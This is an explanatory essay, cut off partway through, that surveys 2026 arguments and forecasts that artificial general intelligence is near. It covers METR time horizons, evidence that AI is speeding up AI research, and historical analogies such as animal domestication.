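# Arguments That Artificial General Intelligence Is Near, and the Historical Analogies Used to Support Them

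## What the claim that general AI is near means, and what an analogy can add to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people can. Narrow programs, by contrast, are limited to particular tasks, like a chess engine that can only play chess. The leading systems of 2026 fit neither description neatly. Most are large language models, programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and use them to write, answer questions and produce software. A single model can draft a contract and then find the bug in a payroll program. Some heads of AI companies, researchers and forecasters believe that AGI is a few years away or has already arrived. Others expect it decades from now, and some doubt that the term refers to anything definite.

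People who think AGI is near often compare AI to earlier advances, such as the taming of animals, the wheel, farming, steam power and electricity. Each of these changed how people lived, and they argue that AI will be the next such change and may be the largest. Much of the confusion in the debate arises because people use "AGI" to mean quite different machines and use the same comparison to support quite different claims.

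### Definitions of AGI, and how they move the date

The best-known definition of AGI comes from the charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter dates from 2018, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), and the company's newer principles put less weight on AGI. Under the charter's definition, a system counts as AGI if it does most paid work better than the people who now do it, without somebody directing every step. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, point out that this does not settle which tasks qualify or what "most" means. For instance, AGI needs capable robots if nursing and plumbing count, but not if only desk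 work does.

A second kind of definition compares AI with a person. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, call a system AGI if it matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They borrow from psychometrics, the science behind intelligence tests, to split cognition into ten abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, vision and several kinds of memory. Each ability is worth 10 points, and 100 points is AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to go on learning from new experience. Both models are now old, so their scores are no guide to the systems of late 2026. The scores still show that a model can be far better than an educated adult at some things and very poor at others, and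 under this definition the strengths cannot make up for the gaps. *A Definition of AGI* also explicitly warns that the score does not directly predict how many jobs AI will automate.

The obvious objection to any such yardstick is that it depends on which humans it uses. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that because people differ enormously in ability, schooling and access to tools, "human-level" has no well-defined reference point, with no agreed list of tasks and no agreed way of adding abilities together. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the population, the tests and equal weights themselves, but different choices would give a different number. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of definition, says the psychometric family's "well-educated adult" is precise but does not settle whether a system qualifies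 if it performs only when prompted.

How much does the choice matter to the date? Metaculus, a website where members forecast future events, runs two questions on the arrival of general AI, each with more than 1,700 forecasters. In mid-2026 the median answer to one was September 2027 and to the other November 2030. The earlier date belongs to what the site calls "weakly general" AI. An early version of that question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, asks for a single system that can:

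- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a human by conversing with it;
- resolve ambiguous sentences that take common sense to understand;
- beat three-quarters of American students on the mathematics part of the SAT, a college entrance exam;
- learn an old Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, from less than 100 hours of play.

The stricter question requires a system to, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to identify the machine, and have enough robotic skill to assemble a model car. These extra requirements presumably account for most of the three-year difference, since the site and the method are the same.

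The wording of a survey question can change the forecast date even when the definition hardly changes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked a smaller group the same about every *occupation*. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues suspect a framing effect but cannot be sure. The second group had first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem more distant. Some respondents may also have forecast when machines would actually be used, although the question was only about feasibility. A gap of nearly seventy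 years between two almost identical questions is a reason to treat any single survey date as highly uncertain.

A claim that AGI is near, or here, is hard to assess until the speaker defines AGI, and speakers often do not. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" in September 2026, he also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, according to the Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'*.

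### Transformative AI and general-purpose technologies

Some researchers prefer a definition based on AI's effects, with no reference to the human mind. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed the term *transformative AI* for AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". A thousand specialised programs that together ran most of the economy would qualify, even if none of them could hold a conversation.

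The problem is the word "comparable". In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) reviewed the literature on past technological change to work out what it might involve. They found that every change people call transformative is *practically irreversible*, meaning that no group, however motivated, could undo it. Trying to abolish electricity now, for example, would bring down hospitals and international trade. Transformative changes differ in breadth (how many parts of life they affect) and extremity (how much they change those parts). The paper uses these two dimensions to define three levels of transformative change.

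*Narrowly transformative* AI would irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. *Transformative* AI would change most important aspects of life and society, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did, and one sign of it would be a rise in productivity across the economy. *Radically transformative* AI would change basic measures of human progress, such as health and income, on the scale of farming or the Industrial Revolution. Karnofsky's "transformative AI" refers only to the highest level, as the term usually does. The labels are confusing, but the distinction is useful because comparing AI to electricity implies a smaller change than comparing it to the Industrial Revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot world output and the capacity to wage war over four thousand years, and both lines bend sharply upward at the Industrial Revolution. They conclude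 that no single technological transformation since has had so broad an effect.

Economists call the middle level a *general-purpose technology*. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term in 1995 for a technology that spreads across most of an economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Electricity is the standard example, since it made light bulbs and telephones possible, and each of those led to more inventions. Steam engines and computers also qualify, and economic historians have listed many others. Nuclear weapons are important but don't qualify, because they have so few uses. (Economists shorten the term to GPT, which is unrelated to the "GPT" in the names of OpenAI's models.) If much of the benefit of a general-purpose technology comes from the follow-on inventions, it may not appear in productivity statistics until long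 after the original technology reaches the market.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone themselves raise a difficulty with the comparison at the top level. They write that historians have no consensus that any one technology alone produced change on the scale of farming or industrialization, though elsewhere they credit the domestication of plants and the steam engine with at least starting it. So anyone who likens AI to the Industrial Revolution is comparing one technology with a cluster of technologies and the social changes that went with them. Their answer is that AI may itself be a cluster, an underlying method that produces language systems, machine vision and robotics together. That is plausible, but it is a claim about AI's future breadth, which the history cannot establish.

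### The form of an argument from analogy

The technology analyst Benedict Evans suggests in *Ways to think about AGI* that people turn to historical analogies because they have no theory to use instead. Nobody has a working account of what general intelligence is, or of why language models do as well as they do, so nobody can calculate how far away AGI is. But if AGI is like nuclear fission, Evans writes, "then you know what to expect, and you know what to do".

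An argument from analogy has four parts. There is a *source case*, which people already understand, and a *target case*, which they do not. There are features that the two share. And there is one further feature, known in the source, that the argument carries over to the target. For instance:

1. Electricity (the source) served nearly every industry, kept improving and prompted other inventions.
2. AI (the target) shares these features, or soon will.
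3. Electricity raised productivity across American manufacturing only two to four decades after factories began to adopt it.
4. So AI will probably take decades to raise productivity too.

The conclusion does not follow with certainty, however many resemblances are added. The analogy's strength depends mostly on whether the shared features had anything to do with the feature carried over. If electricity was slow because factory owners had to replace buildings and machinery, then the breadth of its uses, which AI shares, did not cause the delay, and the analogy gives little reason to expect a similar delay with AI. Sarma and colleagues, whose review is the source of the figure of two to four decades, object along these lines. They argue that software reaches users almost instantly through the internet, that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and that a sufficiently capable AI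 might help with its own introduction. A defender of the analogy can fairly reply that signing up for a chatbot is adoption, and the long delay with electricity came after adoption had begun. The disagreement is now about causes, and evidence can help to settle it.

The same test shows which differences between the two cases matter. Evans's favourite comparison is the Apollo programme. The engineers who sent people to the Moon had a theory of gravity, understood their rockets and knew the distance, whereas the builders of language models can see their models improving but do not know how far they are from AGI. Evans admits that the comparison is flawed because a failed Apollo mission could never have threatened humanity, and some people fear that AGI could. That difference is serious if the subject is risk, but it does not weaken his point, which is about not knowing the distance.

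People who compare AI with past inventions nearly always choose ones that changed the world and leave out the many promising technologies that came to little. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises when examples are picked because of how they turned out. Almost any new technology will look momentous beside the wheel and the steam engine if nobody asks how often equally promising technologies failed.

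Sarma and colleagues write early in their review that AGI is unprecedented and that historical analogies are therefore "of limited value", but a few pages later they use the electrification of factories as an analogy. This is reasonable. An analogy can show that something is possible, since it has happened once, and can suggest a mechanism worth looking for. Judging how likely the event is to happen again requires other evidence.

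### Timing, size and speed

An analogy may bear on when general AI arrives, how large its effects are, or how quickly they spread, and forecasters often confuse these. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three moments: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when people use it in ordinary products; and when it measurably changes productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. Computer scientists usually forecast the first and economists the last, so someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and someone who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. The 2030 date concerns timing and the fifteen-year gap concerns speed, but neither is an estimate of how large the effect will be.

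AI could have a very large impact before AGI arrives, according to experts' forecasts from the spring of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI: a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that this happens, the median year was 2050, with only a 25% chance by 2039. Yet when the same experts ranked AI's impact by 2040, they gave on average a 35% chance that it would match a "technology of the century" such as electricity, 24% that it would match agriculture, and 11% that it would match the rise of humans. Together, these forecasts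 give a 70% chance that AI will rank with electricity or higher by 2040, when most of the experts do not yet expect AGI.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has called AI "more profound than fire or electricity". Even if he is right, the comparison is about the size of AI's effects, so it doesn't show when AGI will arrive. People could have compared computers with electricity in 1960, and some future technology may deserve the comparison in 2100. The comparison also doesn't show how quickly the effects will come. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone accept electricity as a model for how large AI's effects might be, but they think that AI could have those effects much sooner after its introduction, because it builds on information technology that people already use. They can consistently use the analogy for size but not for speed, provided they can give a reason for the difference.

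Timing is the hardest of the three to support with an analogy. The date of one invention is no evidence of when the next will arrive, so forecasting AGI's arrival from history requires more than a single comparison. It requires something like a pattern in the intervals between many inventions, or a record of how accurate earlier forecasts were.

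## Who says general AI is near or already here, and on what evidence

In December 2026, opinions range from the claim by some executives that AGI already exists to forecasts that it will arrive around the middle of the century. Part of the gap comes from differing definitions of AGI. The rest is real disagreement, mostly about whether recent trends in AI will continue and whether they are the right thing to measure.

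### People who say AGI has arrived

Two executives made the best-known claims, both within days of OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman of OpenAI was the more careful. He said that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect, as it once did under an agreement with Microsoft (Siegler reprints the exchange). OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim either (Business Standard, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*).

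Nvidia's Jensen Huang declared the arrival of AGI twice in 2026. In March he used a modest standard, which R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* describes as an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app, which then fades away. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. In August he told investors that AGI was a senseless milestone that AI had already reached for certain tasks, and in September he announced that it had arrived. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out his commercial interest in the claim, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. That interest doesn't make him wrong, but he offered little evidence that others could check.

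Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, objected on this ground. "Declaring victory without a definition simply muddies the waters," he said in response to Huang, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). The complaint applies nearly as well to Brockman, who called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Marcus offered his own ten-point definition and judged that Astra meets one or two of the points. Huang could answer that Marcus also chose the definition that suited him, but other people can at least use it to find that Marcus is mistaken, which they can't do with Huang's September announcement.

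OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming people at most paid work, and Business Standard reports Astra's test results alongside that definition. On OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor. It scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry a workflow through many steps. This is quick progress toward the charter's standard, but a system that fails most of the workflows it attempts seems unlikely to have met it already.

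The result that best supports Brockman comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently an AI works out the rules of an unfamiliar game without instructions. People solve essentially all of the games. Astra scored 99.9% on a custom setup built by OpenAI, and needed on average about half as many actions per level as human players. It scored only 62.7% on the standard setup. The scores differ because the standard setup erases the model's reasoning after every move, to make different companies' results comparable, while OpenAI's setup let Astra keep it. People ordinarily remember what they have just tried, so the higher score is arguably the better guide to what Astra can do. But the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games are closed and rule-bound, unlike the real world.

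### What AI did in 2026

AI systems have done things that most people would have counted as signs of general intelligence a few years ago. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, and that other proofs keep coming, some from Google. In computer security, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws in V8, the engine inside Google's browser. Astra is the first model to reach the level that OpenAI's safety framework calls "Critical", meaning it can break into well-defended systems largely by itself.

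The same generation of models can settle a famous problem in mathematics and still fail at more than half of a set of office workflows. One explanation is that computers can grade only some kinds of work. A program can check a proof written in Lean, but no program can reliably tell whether a plan for reorganising a department is good. One of the main researchers behind the time-horizon work at METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, pointed out in a January 2026 note that companies can train models on anything a computer can grade automatically (METR, 2026). If this is the main cause of the gap, progress should stay fastest where answers are easy to check, and spectacular results in mathematics will make AI seem closer to doing everything else than it is.

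### People who expect it within a few years

The heads of several AI companies have been forecasting AGI for years. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) noted in *AI 2027* that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted it would arrive within five years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2025 that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027. In September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI also has a narrower target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it is making strong progress toward it.

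The most detailed public forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group. Its *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a story in dated instalments in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people at everything. Many readers took the title as a prediction of the date. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI as likely as not, were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in an interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they wrote it because they knew of no good scenario that followed events all the way through.

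The group has revised its dates several times, and it forecasts three different milestones:

- An *Automated Coder* is AI so good at programming that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.
- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* is AI so good at research that the company would rather keep only the AI than have a team of the world's best human researchers without it.
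- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group means this when it says "AGI".

The table gives the median dates of Lifland and of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*. The first two rows come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the last two come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

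| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| About January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The researcher milestone is harder than the coding one, so the forecasts moved further than the table shows. They have moved both later and earlier. When *AI 2027* came out, Lifland's median for a milestone close to the Automated Coder was 2030. He then pushed it back by about two years, and in 2026 brought it forward by much more than that. In November the group gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. The November dates are all conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development.

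### People who expect it around mid-century

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which answered in April and May 2026, put AGI much further off. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) said 2047, and the median expert said 2050. Both dates assume that AGI comes this century. The median expert thought that was only 80% likely, so the 2050 date implies about a 40% chance that AGI exists by then.

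The AI Futures Project expects general AI much sooner than this panel does, and their different definitions don't explain why. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is, if anything, a harder standard than the panel's, since it requires AI to match the best experts rather than just beat 90th-percentile professionals, though the panel also set a limit on cost. Yet Lifland and colleagues give it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, more than twenty years ahead of the panel's median expert. The timing of the survey may explain some of the gap, because the panel answered before Astra, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the November evidence that changed the AI Futures Project's mind. The two groups could also disagree about any of the several steps in the argument that uses this evidence.

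### The argument from trends

The main case for AGI soon uses no historical analogy at all. It runs as follows:

1. The length of task that AI can complete has grown exponentially for several years.
2. If the growth continues, AI will be able to complete projects lasting weeks or months before the end of the decade.
3. Much of AI research consists of writing software and running experiments, so AI that can complete such projects can do much of the research.
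4. Faster research produces better AI sooner, and better AI speeds up the research again.
5. Once AI does nearly all the research, the abilities that AI still lacks will follow within a few years or less.

People sometimes call the loop in step 4 *recursive self-improvement*. The argument's prediction about timing depends on the trend in step 1 continuing and on faster programming leading to faster progress, which does not necessarily follow.

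### How long a task AI can do

The evidence for step 1 is METR's *time horizon*. METR measures how long skilled professionals take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has an AI model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon therefore has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a professional four hours, though the model may finish in minutes. The METR note stresses that the horizon is not how long an AI can work by itself, which is how many people read it.

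Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes. A horizon of one working month, which METR counts as 167 hours, is about 35 times as long, or a little over five doublings. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time as four months. At that rate, the horizon would reach one working month about 20 months after the model's release, in August 2027.

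That calculation depends on two uncertain numbers. METR's own error bars for Opus 4.5 run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Estimates of the doubling time also vary: METR's long-run figure is six to seven months, while an essay called *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* argues for 3.5 months on more recent data. Repeating the same calculation for each combination gives these dates:

| Doubling time | Horizon was 1 h 49 min | Horizon was 4 h 49 min | Horizon was 20 h 25 min |
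|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | October 2027 | May 2027 | October 2026 |
| 4 months | January 2028 | August 2027 | November 2026 |
| 6.5 months | June 2029 | August 2028 | July 2027 |

The dates span less than three years, although the starting figures differ by a factor of eleven. The method's strength is that, with exponential growth, errors in the starting point change the forecast date relatively little. The dates are much more sensitive to changes in the doubling time, which the table assumes is constant. METR's original forecast was later, 2030, because it extended the older trend line, and Opus 4.5 was already above that line.

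Some forecasters think the doubling time will shrink. A person can work on an open-ended project for years, they argue, so a system as capable as a person would have no finite horizon, and the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. Small reductions in the doubling time have a large effect. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months, and the horizon would become unlimited early in 2029. The METR note calls the argument good but says there is little data on how strong the effect will be. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing only the number that sets the strength of this effect can move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to about 2050. A forecast this sensitive to one poorly known number deserves little trust to the nearest year. In August 2026 the group gave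 more weight to a different measure, the speed-up that programmers get from AI.

Critics also doubt that the time horizon measures what people take it to measure. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* looks at how few long tasks METR used. Of the 170 tasks in the original set, 66 take a person between one and thirty seconds, and only seven come from the collection of research problems that take a person at least eight hours. About a third of the tasks in the largest collection also have public solutions, which the models may have seen in training. The METR author replies that the slope of the trend matters more than any one measurement, and that even sizeable errors hardly change it because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000. The author concedes that the shortage of tasks longer than two hours is becoming a problem, and that the times for most of the longest tasks are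 estimates rather than timings of people who did them. If those estimates are wrong in the same direction, METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

Another difficulty is that AI's time horizon depends on the type of task. According to the METR note, horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, and one good 2025 model had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Defenders of the argument can accept this, because step 3 needs AI to be good only at software and research. But they must then explain how AI gains the other abilities in step 5, and extrapolating the software trend does not explain that.

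### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

In early 2025, AI tools made expert programmers slower in a controlled trial by METR. In February 2026, METR reported that newer tools were making them faster, but that its trials had become unreliable, partly because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part and give it up for some tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI examined models' test scores and found that progress on three of four measures became two to three times as fast once companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The fourth measure showed no acceleration.

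The strongest evidence came in November 2026 from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data for eleven weeks and interview about fifteen staff. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and thought that AI was probably responsible for most of it. It saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further progress within twelve months, though it had changed its mind about bottlenecks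 several times as more data came in.

METR also asked Anthropic's staff how much AI helped them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's best internal model felt on average about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. It may seem odd that people who are twelve times as productive make progress only twice as fast. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which Thomas Kwa wrote in February, suggests why. In this model, research output depends on both labour and computing power:

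research output = (human labour ÷ share of tasks that AI cannot do)^α × (computing power)^ζ

When AI can do half the tasks, people concentrate on the other half and their labour goes twice as far, rising to a hundred times as far when AI can do 99%. But the exponent on labour, α, is small, between 0.1 and 0.35 on Kwa's assumptions, because researchers soon have to wait for computers to test their ideas. Under this formula, a twelvefold gain in labour multiplies output by 1.3 to 2.4, which agrees well with METR's findings. The staff's estimates may still be too high, since people judge their own productivity poorly, but a twelvefold gain for researchers is compatible with a twofold gain in progress.

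Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid accelerating other developers, and that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much, and he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. The assessment also covers only Anthropic and relies heavily on the company's own index. If Anthropic has tuned its models to the kinds of test in the index, progress on other work may have been slower.

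OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), from the same month, estimates how often the company's agents finished staff members' ordinary research tasks without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the software that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that researchers also complained of poor research judgement and of work that looked finished but contained mistakes.

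Agents that succeed 46% of the time on real research tasks of two to four hours have a time horizon of about that length or a little less. METR's tests had put Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours a year earlier, and the trend would imply between 16 and 32 hours by October 2026, depending on the doubling time. The horizon on real research therefore seems to be roughly five to ten times shorter than on the benchmark. A likely reason, according to the METR note, is that benchmark tasks are self-contained and well-defined, while real ones often require knowledge of a large project. OpenAI's tasks are also not a random sample, since staff choose what to delegate.

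The gap is a serious objection to reading the benchmark trend as a forecast of what AI will do at work, but a weaker objection to the argument as a whole. If the real horizon is an eighth of the benchmark's and both double every four months, AI's performance on real work trails the benchmark by three doublings, or one year. Only a widening gap would defeat the argument. OpenAI's success rates at least doubled in seven months, so there is no sign yet that performance on real work has stalled while benchmark results improve.

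A similar dispute surrounded *AI 2027*. Earlier in 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in its scenario. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this figure mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, and that AI's speed-up of research, which drives the story, was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. The scenario's defenders replied that the revenue of the leading AI companies had overtaken the prediction. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but it is only indirect evidence that AI speeds up research. METR's assessment addressed the speed-up directly. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI is now making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which puts the speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

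### How much the November evidence should change the forecasts

The AI Futures Project responded with the sharp revision to 2027, using several methods. Extending recent trends in straight lines or simple curves gives a Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Running the group's full model and keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate gives February 2027. The second method is weak because it relies on rare runs of a model that had just been badly wrong. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues say they do not yet know why the model went wrong. It may underestimate future progress as it did recent progress, or it may be structurally unsound, in which case even the runs that match METR's estimate are not a useful guide.

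Mowshowitz thinks fast progress is likely and dangerous, but he considers the revision too large. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and argues that people who changed their minds sharply in November should have done so gradually over the months before. He also warns that small errors in measuring how fast an exponential is accelerating lead to large errors in the predicted date. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.3 to 3, which is wide enough to allow such errors.

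Kwa's model is a useful check on the AI Futures Project's early dates because it leaves out the features that produce them. It assumes that AI never automates all of AI research, that people remain the bottleneck on the rest, and that abilities grow faster than exponentially only if the inputs do. Even so, it gives a median date of 2032 for the automation of 99% of AI research. Kwa suspects that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or governments or companies slow it down. He admits that the parameters are mostly educated guesses, and the model can't be tested on earlier years because AI did very little of the research before 2025.

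*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* suggests that money could limit progress. Much of the progress so far has come from buying more chips, and after about 2030, continuing to scale at the present rate would cost trillions of dollars. The essay therefore expects AGI either during the current burst of spending or considerably later, because progress will slow when spending does. It concludes that at least one of three things must be true: AI systems can reach top scores on the benchmarks without AGI following, the recent pace is temporary, or AGI will arrive in the late 2020s. Marcus holds something like the first two. He regards the link between more computing power and better models as an empirical regularity, like the trend in the number of transistors on a chip, which held for decades and then faded. The proofs and the METR findings make it hard to argue that the link is visibly fading in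 late 2026, but they do not rule out a slowdown in 2030. A forecaster who expects one could reasonably put AGI decades away on the same evidence Lifland has.

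## Animal domestication

People domesticate a species by controlling its feeding, movement and breeding for many generations, until it differs from its wild relatives. Writers who place AI in a line of great inventions often put domestication near the start, beside fire and the wheel. The comparison might help in estimating how large AI's effects will be and how fast they will arrive, but like any single comparison, it cannot be used to predict when AGI will be built. Archaeologists now know enough about the size and speed of domestication's effects to test the comparison.

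### Lists of great inventions

López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente (2024), in *Can Transformative AI Shape a New Age for Our Civilization?*, review the inventions they think advanced civilisation and ask whether AI belongs among them. Their list runs from fire, domestication, the wheel and writing through the printing press, steam, electricity and penicillin to computers and the internet. They treat the domestication of animals and plants as a single achievement that gave people reliable food, labour, transport, wool and leather, and so made settled communities, specialised work and trade networks possible. AI has only a provisional place at the end of the list. For a firm place, they think AI would need to transfer knowledge between fields, reason about causes as well as correlations, and have far more computing power. The models of late 2026 already do a good deal of this transfer between fields.

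*Economic Transformations*, a 2005 book by the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, lists 24 general-purpose technologies in all of history. Its definition is close to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's, but it also requires a single, recognisable technology with many different uses. The domestication of plants comes first and the domestication of animals second. Later entries include the water wheel, the three-masted sailing ship, railways and lean production, a way of organising factories. AI was added only in later versions of the list. The 2005 version did include nanotechnology, which was still mostly a promise, so the list was partly a forecast despite its explicit criteria.

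People use such lists to argue that AI will be important, and sometimes that it will turn out well. In a column for The Washington Times (2026), Michael McKenna names fifteen advances, from farming and the domestication of animals to television and computers. He imagines the first person who fenced in animals facing angry neighbours who worried about everyone who lived by hunting. McKenna concedes that AI will make some people very rich, as he thinks every innovation since domestication has. But he argues that each advance made life better for everybody, because otherwise people would not have adopted it. He also expects AI to arrive slowly, since some earlier innovations took a generation or two to have much effect.

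Technologies are on such lists because they changed the world, so anyone who adds AI has already assumed the conclusion. The lists also suffer from a selection effect. López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente acknowledge that other technologies once seemed just as disruptive and then "fell by the wayside", but they don't count these failures. AI could meet Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's criteria without ever becoming AGI, since the internet already meets them.

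McKenna's claims are about what happened in the past, so archaeologists can check them, and domestication is a hard case for him.

### When people domesticated animals

Dogs were the only domestic animals before farming, according to *Genomic history of early dogs in Europe*. *Dogs were widely distributed across western Eurasia during the Palaeolithic* reports genomes from dogs that lived in Türkiye 15,800 years ago and in Britain 14,300 years ago. These dogs were genetically similar although they lived among culturally different hunter-gatherers, so those groups probably exchanged dogs. Some people therefore kept dogs for about four thousand years while continuing to hunt and gather.

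Goats and sheep followed in Southwest Asia. *Herded and hunted goat genomes from the dawn of domestication* dates the start of crop and livestock domestication there to after about 9600 BC, when a cold period ended, and fully integrated farming to 7500 BC. At Aşıklı Höyük, a village in central Türkiye, the change was gradual. Villagers at first caught wild lambs and kids and raised them for several months before slaughter, as a living store of meat. *Epipalaeolithic animal tending to Neolithic herding at Abu Hureyra, Syria (12,800–7,800 calBP)* reports that this grew into large-scale herding over about a thousand years.

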